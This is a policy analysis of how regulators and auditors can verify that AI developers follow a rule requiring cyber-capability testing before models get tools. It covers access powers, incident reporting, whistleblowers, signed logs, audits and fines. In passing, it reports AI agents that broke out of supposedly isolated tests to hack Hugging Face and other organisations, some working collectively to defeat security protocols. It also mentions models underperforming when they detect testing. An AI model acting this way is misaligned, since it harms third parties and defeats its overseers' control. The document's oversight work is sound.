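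The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, source code, and hosting infrastructure, along with the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise, the developer would learn which weaknesses the regulator was looking for and could train the next version to do well on those questions.

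These tests can show what a model can do and whether the developer's reported scores are accurate. If the developer reported that a model failed a set of hacking challenges, and officials with ordinary tools get the same model through half of them in a week, the developer should explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy alone doesn't prove a breach, since the officials may have had better tools or more luck, but it helps them decide which transcripts to request next.

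Testing a model in October reveals almost nothing about what staff did in March, because the model contains no record of whether the developer tested it before connecting it to company code. A regulator needs documents and interviews to find that out, and the AI Office has fewer such powers over models than over AI systems. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview people when investigating AI systems within its exclusive competence. Articles 91 and 92, which deal with models, mention neither inspections nor interviews.

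Developers can game an evaluation by supplying a slightly different version of the model from the one their staff use, such as one with extra safety training. Comparing a fingerprint of the weights with the developer's deployment records would expose the switch, if the records are accurate. Developers can also hinder evaluators more crudely by giving them a slow connection or capping their queries, but the regulation forbids constraints that materially impede the work. The model may also underperform because it detects that it is being tested, and access to its internal state may help officials notice this.

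The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Incident reports and the Hugging Face break-in

Incident reports start from something that went wrong, so they can reveal conduct that nobody had thought to ask about. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. Under the EU code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms, such as those to health or property.

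California requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company and injured no one, the developer would probably have to report it only if it fit this last category.

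The events of July 2026 show how such a case comes to light. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack during a test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

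The first public sign therefore came from the victim. OpenAI's internal records then connected the attack to its agents, and outside investigators with access to the agents' messages and reasoning worked out how the agents had cooperated. Formal reporting came after the victim's disclosure. A Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. The companies deserve credit for this, and it is compatible with Virkkunen's later remark that Brussels learned of some other cases from the press.

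In Anthropic's case, Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Routine paperwork would have revealed very little about this, because a safety framework or test plan would have described the environments as isolated, as the developer believed they were. A record of the test machines' outgoing connections would have contradicted the plan, but only someone who compared the two would have noticed.

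Anthropic's disclosure also shows a weakness in the deadlines. The company announced its three break-ins on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the evaluations back to April. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't prevent slow discovery and can even slightly reward it, because a developer that reviews its logs once a quarter will have fewer incidents to report than one that reviews them every night. The cyber-test rule could close this gap by requiring developers to review outgoing connections by a set date after every test.

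Developers can also report fewer incidents by classifying an event as a near miss or a configuration error. The regulator's behaviour affects how often they do this. OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward, and both may now face formal proceedings. There may be good grounds for those proceedings, but other developers will notice if coming forward seems to leave a company worse off than staying silent.

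The AI Act's scope may also limit which records an enforcer can demand. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act does not cover models still being tested. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as it did with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission has good grounds to demand the records of a test that went wrong in this way, but much weaker grounds to demand those of an uneventful internal test, which an enforcer of the cyber-test rule would need most often.

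### Employees

Employees can report facts missing from the files, such as that a manager shortened a test, that everyone knew the tools were broken, or that an officer signed without reading. Their testimony is often the only evidence of what people knew at the time. But an engineer sees only one part of a project, may misunderstand the rest, and may have a grievance. A tip is most valuable when it identifies a document the regulator can request, because the document can then support the case without the witness.

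SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

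The job restriction excludes many useful witnesses. An engineer who connected an untested model to company code is the person most likely to know it happened, but may have no responsibility for safety. General California law protects employees who report legal violations, but someone deciding whether to risk their career would want to know in advance which law applies.

The EU's channel is open to more people. Help Net Security describes a whistleblower tool for anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can write in any EU language through a secure inbox, track their report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Follow-up questions are useful because a first anonymous message rarely contains the model name, date and file location that an investigator needs. A separate complaints tool is open to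 the public, but users must identify themselves, and it does not cover the obligations on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer through a third route.

Anonymity is particularly important for staff in California. Among outside authorities, SB 53 protects disclosure only to the state's Attorney General and federal authorities, not to foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who writes to a regulator in Brussels might be breaking a confidentiality agreement without protection from the state's whistleblower law. European protection against retaliation would be difficult to enforce against an American employer over a job in the United States.

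A developer can weaken this channel without threatening anyone. It can divide work so that few people see both the test results and the access records, or route every safety concern through its lawyers and then claim legal privilege over the discussion. Anonymity may also offer little protection in small teams, because if only four people knew about the shortened test, the company can narrow its search to them.

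### Measuring the computation

Technical verification is intended to replace a developer's claims with evidence from its machines. Many of the mechanisms in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are designed for rival governments, and a regulator dealing with one company can start with simpler versions.

**Compute accounting** estimates how much training a developer has done. A common approximation of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26, the threshold in SB 53. The regulator can check this against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. A cluster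 of 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches the threshold in about 29 days. Chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity bills provide independent checks on the developer's figures.

A large gap between the two totals suggests an undeclared training run. The estimate is too coarse to show whether a cyber test took place, because such a test uses a tiny fraction of the computing that training does. A developer can obscure the totals by spreading a run across affiliates and rented data centres, or by describing training as research or customer service.

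**Signed logs** let a regulator check that records were made at the time and have not been changed since. When a relevant event occurs, such as a test ending or a model gaining access to a tool, software writes an entry and computes its hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the entry does. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing every later hash. The developer signs the latest hash and sends it to the regulator each day, which reveals nothing about the log's contents. If a dispute later arises about events in March, the developer hands over that month's log, and the regulator recomputes the hashes and compares them with those it received at the time.

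The comparison can prove that nobody has rewritten the log since March, but not that the entries were true when made or that the log covered every machine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to tie logs to real training. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later submit a record of the training run, and an inspector would repeat a small, randomly chosen part of it to see whether the resulting weights matched. The method depends on a reliable inventory of chips, because a developer could still run something on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

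**Hardware attestation** provides evidence about what software a particular machine is running. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the loaded software. The regulator sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an answer recorded earlier, when the machine was running approved software.

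Attestation protects data from other people's software and from many remote attackers, but a developer under inspection owns the building and can open the machine. *TEE.fail* (2025) extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines by attaching a device costing less than $1,000 to the memory of current server processors. With such a key, a developer could forge the attested answers. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would make this harder, but the evidence would then depend partly on physical inspection, which a foreign regulator may have no power to carry out.

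**A secure enclosure** lets two parties run a test without showing each other their secrets. The developer supplies an encrypted model, and a security agency supplies encrypted hacking challenges. Each side releases its decryption key only after attestation shows that the machine is running software both have approved. The test runs inside the enclosure, and only an agreed result leaves, perhaps a signed score. This would solve much of the secrecy problem in the cyber test, where the developer wants to protect its weights and the agency wants to protect its targets. But a score alone hides faults in the test that only someone reading the transcripts would notice, and letting people read more of the transcripts increases how much can leak.

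Compute accounting and signed logs are usable now. Compute accounting requires honest purchase and power records, while signed logs require only ordinary software and a regulator willing to store the hashes. Attestation is commercially available on recent AI chips and works for a single evaluation on a few machines if someone both sides trust controls the room. No one has shown that it works across a whole training cluster when the owner is determined to cheat. A simple enclosure, with an offline machine in a locked room and staff from both sides present, is also possible today. Enclosures that rival governments would trust are still a research problem.

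Even perfect versions of these methods could confirm only which computation ran, on which machine and when, not whether the judgement based on it was sound. For example, a log can prove that the officer signed at 14:05 after 20 days of testing, but the tests may still have been too easy.

### Evidence for each part of the cyber-test rule

No single source of evidence covers the whole rule. For each element, the table lists the evidence most likely to establish it and what a regulator could not see without its own auditors or evaluators inside the company.

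| Element of the rule | Best evidence | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The developer meets the thresholds for computing power and revenue | Audited accounts; compute estimates checked against chip purchases and power bills | Training through affiliates, or under another label |
| Testing ends before the model gets tools | Signed logs of test results and access, with hashes sent to the regulator daily | Access on machines that the log does not cover |
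| Tests last 20 business days, on the least restricted version and with good tools | Full transcripts and machine records; the regulator's own test of the same version | How hard the testers tried |
| An independent officer signs and treats doubt as a positive result | The signed decision and the drafts behind it; employees' accounts | Private pressure on the officer; doubts nobody wrote down |
| The developer keeps records for five years | Requests for records of randomly chosen tests | Discussions and trial runs that left no record |
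| The developer reports departures within five business days | Employees' reports; incident reports compared with the developer's filings | Departures that nobody noticed |
| Changes to the test list take effect after 30 days | Dated filings held by the regulator | Unofficial runs that revealed the score before the developer filed its list |

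## Organising audits whose findings can be trusted

An auditor inside a developer can see much of what the cyber-test rule leaves hidden from a regulator, such as the drafts behind an officer's signature or the trial runs that nobody filed. Whether outsiders should believe the auditor depends on decisions made before the work starts: who picks the auditor, who pays the fee, what access the auditor gets, what question the audit answers, how sure the auditor must be before signing, who reads the report and who checks the auditor.

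In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. Because auditors know the company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, it rarely needs to ask for a false report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a firm to audit them each year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the board tried a different arrangement.

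The existing system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certificates. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

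The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new arrangement and left the others under the old one. Each plant in the reformed group had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges held a different class of certificate and never audited such plants, so they weren't checking their own competitors.

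In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they measured the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check in standard deviations, then averaged these differences into one score per auditor. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

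Near the end of that year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, and their readings were compared with the auditors'. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading or a violation.

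Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points. Their pollution readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those of auditors under the old system, whose readings were too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully when plants could not choose or dismiss them, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

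An independent survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Better audits seem to have reduced pollution here because a regulator was ready to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks leaves room for bribes. Back-checks alone are weak if auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Outside the randomised comparison, they found evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further.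 Around three in ten plants in both groups still submitted no audit in a given year, even though the law allowed the board to close them for it.

### Which auditors report more violations

Audit results also vary with the auditors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. In these audits, one large auditing firm checked whether suppliers followed the codes of conduct that multinational companies had imposed on them, which covered matters such as working conditions.

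Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the same supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors concentrate on the problems they already know, and that some grow too close to the managers they inspect. They point to a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

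The study shows associations, and it had no equivalent of the Gujarat experiment's second readings to establish how many violations each factory really had. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply be better run. But the finding on payment agrees with the experiment's, which makes better management less likely to be the full explanation.

The finding on returning auditors is hard to apply to AI. Few people can judge a test of dangerous cyber capability, and developers would rather not explain their systems to strangers every year, so the same few specialists will probably keep coming back. An auditor who knows the systems will also catch things that a newcomer would miss. A sensible compromise is to keep some specialists on the team but replace its leader and at least one other member each year.

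### What carries over to AI

A government could copy the financial side of the Gujarat reform with little change. It would charge every covered developer a levy, set an audit fee high enough to pay for proper work, and draw the auditor from a list of qualified firms. Developers would reasonably object that an assigned auditor might also work for a competitor. The government could let a developer reject an auditor for a documented conflict of interest, as long as the developer did not choose the replacement.

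The small number of developers is a bigger problem, because it leaves too few audits to rank auditors reliably. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, enough to rank them by accuracy and pay them accordingly. A ranking of four firms that each complete two audits a year would mostly reflect luck. Assigning auditors at random would still help with only four firms, because a developer couldn't drop the one that found a problem.

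The back-check is the hardest part to copy. A second team can sample the same outlet ten days later and get a comparable reading, but no one can repeat the judgement an officer made in March that the cyber tests were adequate. A second auditor can read the same file, but if the two auditors disagree, the cause may be dishonesty, carelessness or ordinary disagreement among experts. Paying auditors for agreement would then be harmful, because they would learn to predict the second opinion instead of forming their own.

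Parts of a cyber-test audit can still be repeated. A second auditor can compare the signature time with the access log, count the business days of testing, and check that the transcripts exist. If the developer has kept the model's weights and the original tools, someone can also rerun a sample of the tests. An audit report should therefore separate these factual findings from the auditor's opinion on quality. The regulator could have another firm redo a random fifth of the factual checks, and could attach consequences to errors. It could also commission a second opinion on quality in a few cases and publish how often experts differ.

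Another way to test an auditor is to plant a known fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. In an AI audit, the regulator might arrange for one approval in the records to lack a signature. The regulator would need the developer's help to do this, so the test would catch a careless auditor but not one whom the developer had warned.

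### The question, the access and the degree of certainty

Auditors can answer three different questions: whether a developer followed its safety framework, whether the framework was good enough, and whether the model is safe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Homewood and colleagues, concentrates on the first question and leaves the framework's adequacy to other reviews. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

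Enforcers most need to know whether a developer followed its own framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers that do not. Competent auditors are also most likely to agree on this question, but their answer still depends on the framework's wording. An auditor examining the release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed an interpretation of the disputed clause in OpenAI's framework. If the developer supplies that interpretation, the audit will confirm whatever the developer already believed. The auditor should ask the regulator how to read such clauses before starting, or report the result under both readings.

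An auditor's conclusion also has to match the access they had. Accountants report only that nothing suspicious came to their attention after a review, but state that the accounts are fair after a fuller examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a similar scale for AI with four assurance levels. The lowest is an audit of one system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

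The table applies this idea to the cyber-test rule. The steps are an illustration and not Brundage and colleagues' own definitions.

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor could then conclude |
|---|---|
| Documents that the developer selects, and interviews with staff it puts forward | The developer has a procedure that matches the rule, and its documents are consistent with one another |
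| Complete lists of models, tests and access grants, from which the auditor picks a sample; private interviews | In the sample, testing ended and the officer signed before the model got tools |
| Direct access to logs, machines and the model, with time to repeat some tests | The reported results are accurate, and there was no early access on the systems that the logs cover |
| Continuous access, with evidence from chips, power use or other sources that the developer cannot alter alone | The developer followed the rule throughout the period, even if it tried to hide a breach |

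A company could arrange roughly the access in the top row next week, while the bottom row needs verification tools that are still partly a research problem. An auditor who has only the access in the top row but signs the conclusion in the third misleads the reader, even if every document is genuine. The second row is probably the minimum that is useful for enforcement, because the auditor chooses what to examine and a developer can no longer pass by preparing one good file.

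An auditor can also calculate how likely a sample is to reveal a breach. Suppose a developer gave models access to tools several thousand times last year, and 5% of those grants came before the officer had signed. If the auditor checks 20 grants at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Checking 60 raises it to about 95%. If only 1% of the grants were early, checking 60 would reveal a breach less than half the time. A rule could therefore state the breach rate that an audit must be able to detect and let the auditor work out the sample size. These figures assume a complete list of grants, because a sample of any size would miss a model that an engineer had connected on an unlisted machine.

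### The audit rules now in law

California's SB 53 does not require outside audits. In September 2026, the state enacted two more laws that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one.

The first is AB 1405, whose enacted text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. Earlier drafts would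 also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law doesn't, so they can join the developer within days of finishing the audit.

The law's requirements for the audit report are good. The auditor must state the scope, the results and their basis, whether the developer followed its internal safety protocols, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. An enforcer who read about those gaps would know which row of the table the auditor had reached. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, twice as long as records must be kept under the cyber-test rule. But while the auditor must give the report to the developer, the law does not require anyone to send it to the state.

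SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they must show expertise in assessing AI risks and report every year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence. The company they assess may pay them at market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

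The law also gives developers a modest reason to commission an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier versions offered much stronger protection, first by making certification a defence to liability and later by creating a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature was probably right to drop both while developers pick their own verifiers, because developers would have a strong reason to pick lenient ones if certification helped them win lawsuits. A legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could presumably also hurt a developer that ignored the faults the auditor found.

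California's safeguards are mostly the kind that Gujarat already had before the experiment, when 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. In both systems, auditors need credentials, must avoid conflicts of interest and can lose their place on a list, but the audited company chooses and pays them. Gujarat let an auditor keep a client for three years, whereas California sets no limit. California also doesn't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work. The state agency may investigate after receiving a complaint, but the people best placed to complain are the auditor's own staff and the developer, which is unlikely to object to leniency. AB 1405 does protect the auditor's employees from retaliation when they report misconduct.

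The comparison is imperfect because California's auditors will have fewer clients and face more public scrutiny than a firm measuring effluent in Surat, and a scandal at one frontier developer could put an audit firm out of business. But reputation did not keep supply-chain auditors strict, and the state would lose little by adding back-checks through the regulations that AB 1405 allows the agency to adopt.

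Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines in both laws nine days after signing them. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents working, sometimes collectively, to defeat their developers' security protocols. Mondaq reports that the order moved the deadline for the verification organisations' criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. For the register of auditors, which was originally due on 1 January 2029, the same analysis gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. December is more likely, because The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom as saying that oversight of auditors would come forward "by a full year". The ban on unregistered audits still starts on 1 January 2029.

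SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author. His office calls it the first law of its kind in the country, but the law firm WilmerHale (Mondaq, 2026) says Connecticut and Virginia already have similar verification laws.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so developers cannot commission an audit only in years when they expect a flattering result, as California allows. More states may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

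The federal government has preferred a voluntary accord, which no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). WilmerHale describes the meeting as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. A developer can keep a promise to have an auditor by choosing a friendly firm and giving it an easy question, so the clause will matter only if the companies also bind themselves on scope, access and publication.

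### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could help with the problem of past judgements. A visiting auditor in October has to reconstruct what a team decided in March, when an embedded evaluator could have read the test plan, asked why the agent had poor tools, and made a note that day. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) describes the promised access as "employee-like", which would go well beyond the selected documents in the top row of the table.

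It is unclear whether either company has such evaluators working yet. The evaluators' terms may matter more than their start date, especially the terms on what they may publish, which are disputed. A developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, most easily when the evaluator has found something embarrassing.

California may turn the promise into a duty. One proposal reported in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* would require frontier developers to host a verification organisation that audits them regularly on site. Another would require verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file under state law. The governor appointed experts to work on the order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026), and their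 recommendations were due on 16 November.

An evaluator who works among a developer's staff is also an extreme case of an auditor who returns to the same company. After a year together, the evaluator needs some courage to report that a colleague's test was a sham, and no longer notices when familiar practices are odd. The state could limit each person's stay to perhaps a year, let evaluators report to the regulator without the developer's permission, and send a separate firm to repeat some of their checks. Embedding works best as a way to give auditors access, and someone outside the developer still needs to choose and pay them.

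### Signs of a failing audit system

A regulator can often tell that audits have gone wrong without proving that any single one is false. In Gujarat, the clearest sign was a cluster of readings just under the limit. In AI, the equivalent might be a series of capability scores slightly below the level that triggers safeguards. A cluster of test durations at the required minimum means little, because honest developers will plan for 20 business days of testing if the rule demands 20. In either case, clustering is a reason to repeat some measurements, though it doesn't prove fraud.

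A low price can also be a sign that an audit was not done properly. Plants in Gujarat paid less for their audits than the required sampling would have cost. A regulator that knows roughly how many specialist days a cyber-test audit takes can estimate its cost, and can ask a firm that charged a tenth of that how it did the work.

A long run of audits without an adverse opinion is suspicious too, but with so few developers it takes years to become strong evidence. Suppose that a competent auditor would find a serious fault in one audit out of five. Five developers audited once a year would still have about an 11% chance of going two years without an adverse opinion. The chance of going six years without one is about 0.1%. An enforcer can't wait that long and will learn more in the meantime from back-checks.

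Dependence on one client is easier to see. If a single developer provides most of an auditor's income, losing that client could close the firm. Some concentration is almost unavoidable in a market with five or ten large customers, which is another argument for a central pool. Until one exists, the regulator could ask every registered auditor what share of its income comes from each developer and its affiliates.

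Settling the scope of an audit after the results are known may be the most damaging practice. For example, an auditor might find that engineers connected three untested variants to company code, and the parties might then agree that the audit covered only models intended for release. The final report could omit the finding without stating anything false. AB 1405 requires the report to state its scope but does not say when the parties must settle it. A remedy that takes little effort is for the auditor to file the scope and sampling method with the regulator before the work begins, and to record any later change in the report with its date and the name of the person who asked for it.

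## Setting inspection rates and penalties when detection is uncertain

An honest audit changes a developer's behavior only if an adverse report would lead to a penalty. How large the penalty must be depends on how much the developer gains by breaking the rule and how often the regulator catches violators. Legislatures usually set the maximum fine in advance, which leaves the regulator to decide how often to inspect.

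### When a breach pays

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which first appeared in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to get more out of it than they could by spending the same time and resources on something else. For a company that cares only about the average financial result, a breach does not pay if

*d* × *F* > *G*

The gain, *G*, is the extra profit the company makes by breaking the rule instead of following it. The penalty, *F*, is for now just the fine. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that the regulator both finds the breach and proves it well enough to impose the penalty. The company keeps *G* whether or not it pays *F*.

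*d* is usually lower than it looks because the regulator has to examine the model, find the breach and have evidence that holds up. If a regulator examines 60% of new models, an examination reveals 60% of breaches, and the evidence holds up in 75% of those cases, *d* is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 27%.

The cyber-test rule requires 20 business days of testing, so a developer that skips the tests can release its model four weeks sooner. If the developer has a yearly turnover of $40 billion and the new model accounts for a tenth of its revenue, the gain is $40 billion × 1/10 × 4/52, or about $0.31 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion. The expected fine is larger than the gain once the probability of detection, *d*, exceeds 0.31/1.2, or about 26%.

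All of these figures except the 3% are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them.

| Assumption changed | Gain | Fine | Break-even detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.31 billion | $1.2 billion | 26% |
| Half of the extra revenue goes on costs | $0.15 billion | $1.2 billion | 13% |
| The new model brings in a quarter of revenue | $0.77 billion | $1.2 billion | 64% |
| It brings in a quarter of revenue, and the release comes eight weeks early | $1.54 billion | $1.2 billion | Above 100% |
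| The Commission imposes a third of the maximum | $0.31 billion | $0.4 billion | 77% |
| The fine depends on an earlier year with half the turnover | $0.31 billion | $0.6 billion | 51% |

The developer's size makes no difference in the first five rows, because the gain and the fine are both shares of the same turnover. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so a breach worth more than that is profitable even if the regulator catches it every time. The last row matters for companies growing as fast as frontier developers. The EU's text refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year" but doesn't specify whether that year precedes the breach or the decision. If it precedes the decision, a slow investigation of a growing company raises the maximum fine.

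In Becker's model, a risk-neutral offender responds equally to a 10% rise in *d* or *F*. Detection requires spending on staff and equipment, while a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy in theory is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. People with judicial experience tend to think that certainty of detection deters more than severity. Becker showed that this would be true of offenders who like risk, and cited consistent data on seven serious crimes. Large companies probably behave differently from the people who commit such crimes, but a regulator that cannot raise fines above a statutory maximum has to improve detection anyway if it wants to deter more.

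### The fines now in law

The EU's maximum is in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The American figures come from SB 53 (Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, 2025), the RAISE Act (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*) and SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The last column applies each maximum to the developer in the first row of the previous table.

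| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Start | Break-even detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission | August 2026 | 26% |
| California | $1 million per violation | The Attorney General, in court | January 2026 | None for a single violation |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The Attorney General, in court | January 2027 | None for a single violation |
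| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The Attorney General, in court | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | None for a single violation |

The law firm Freshfields reads the EU's percentage as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a developer could not reduce the fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The AI Act's better-known maximum of 7% or €35 million is for AI practices that the Act prohibits (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter XII*), so it does not apply to these duties.

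California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with a turnover of $40 billion takes in about every 13 minutes. Even if the state were certain to catch the developer in the example, that fine would leave the developer about $307 million better off. Fines would match the gain only if a court counted 308 separate violations, and the penalty section does not define how to count them. Counting each of the 28 days would give 28 violations and at most $28 million in fines, while counting each time staff gave an untested model access to a tool might give close to 308. In New York and Illinois, 104 violations would be enough, because later violations carry higher fines.

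From 2028, a developer that departs from its framework might face enforcement by all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as a de facto national standard. But three first-violation fines would total only $3 million, or about 1% of the gain.

Lawmakers had considered larger penalties. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the old amounts would have fallen far short in this example. SB 1047, an unsuccessful Californian bill from 2024, came closer. It tied fines to the cost of computing, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future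 of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to compute, the fine for a second violation could have been up to $300 million.

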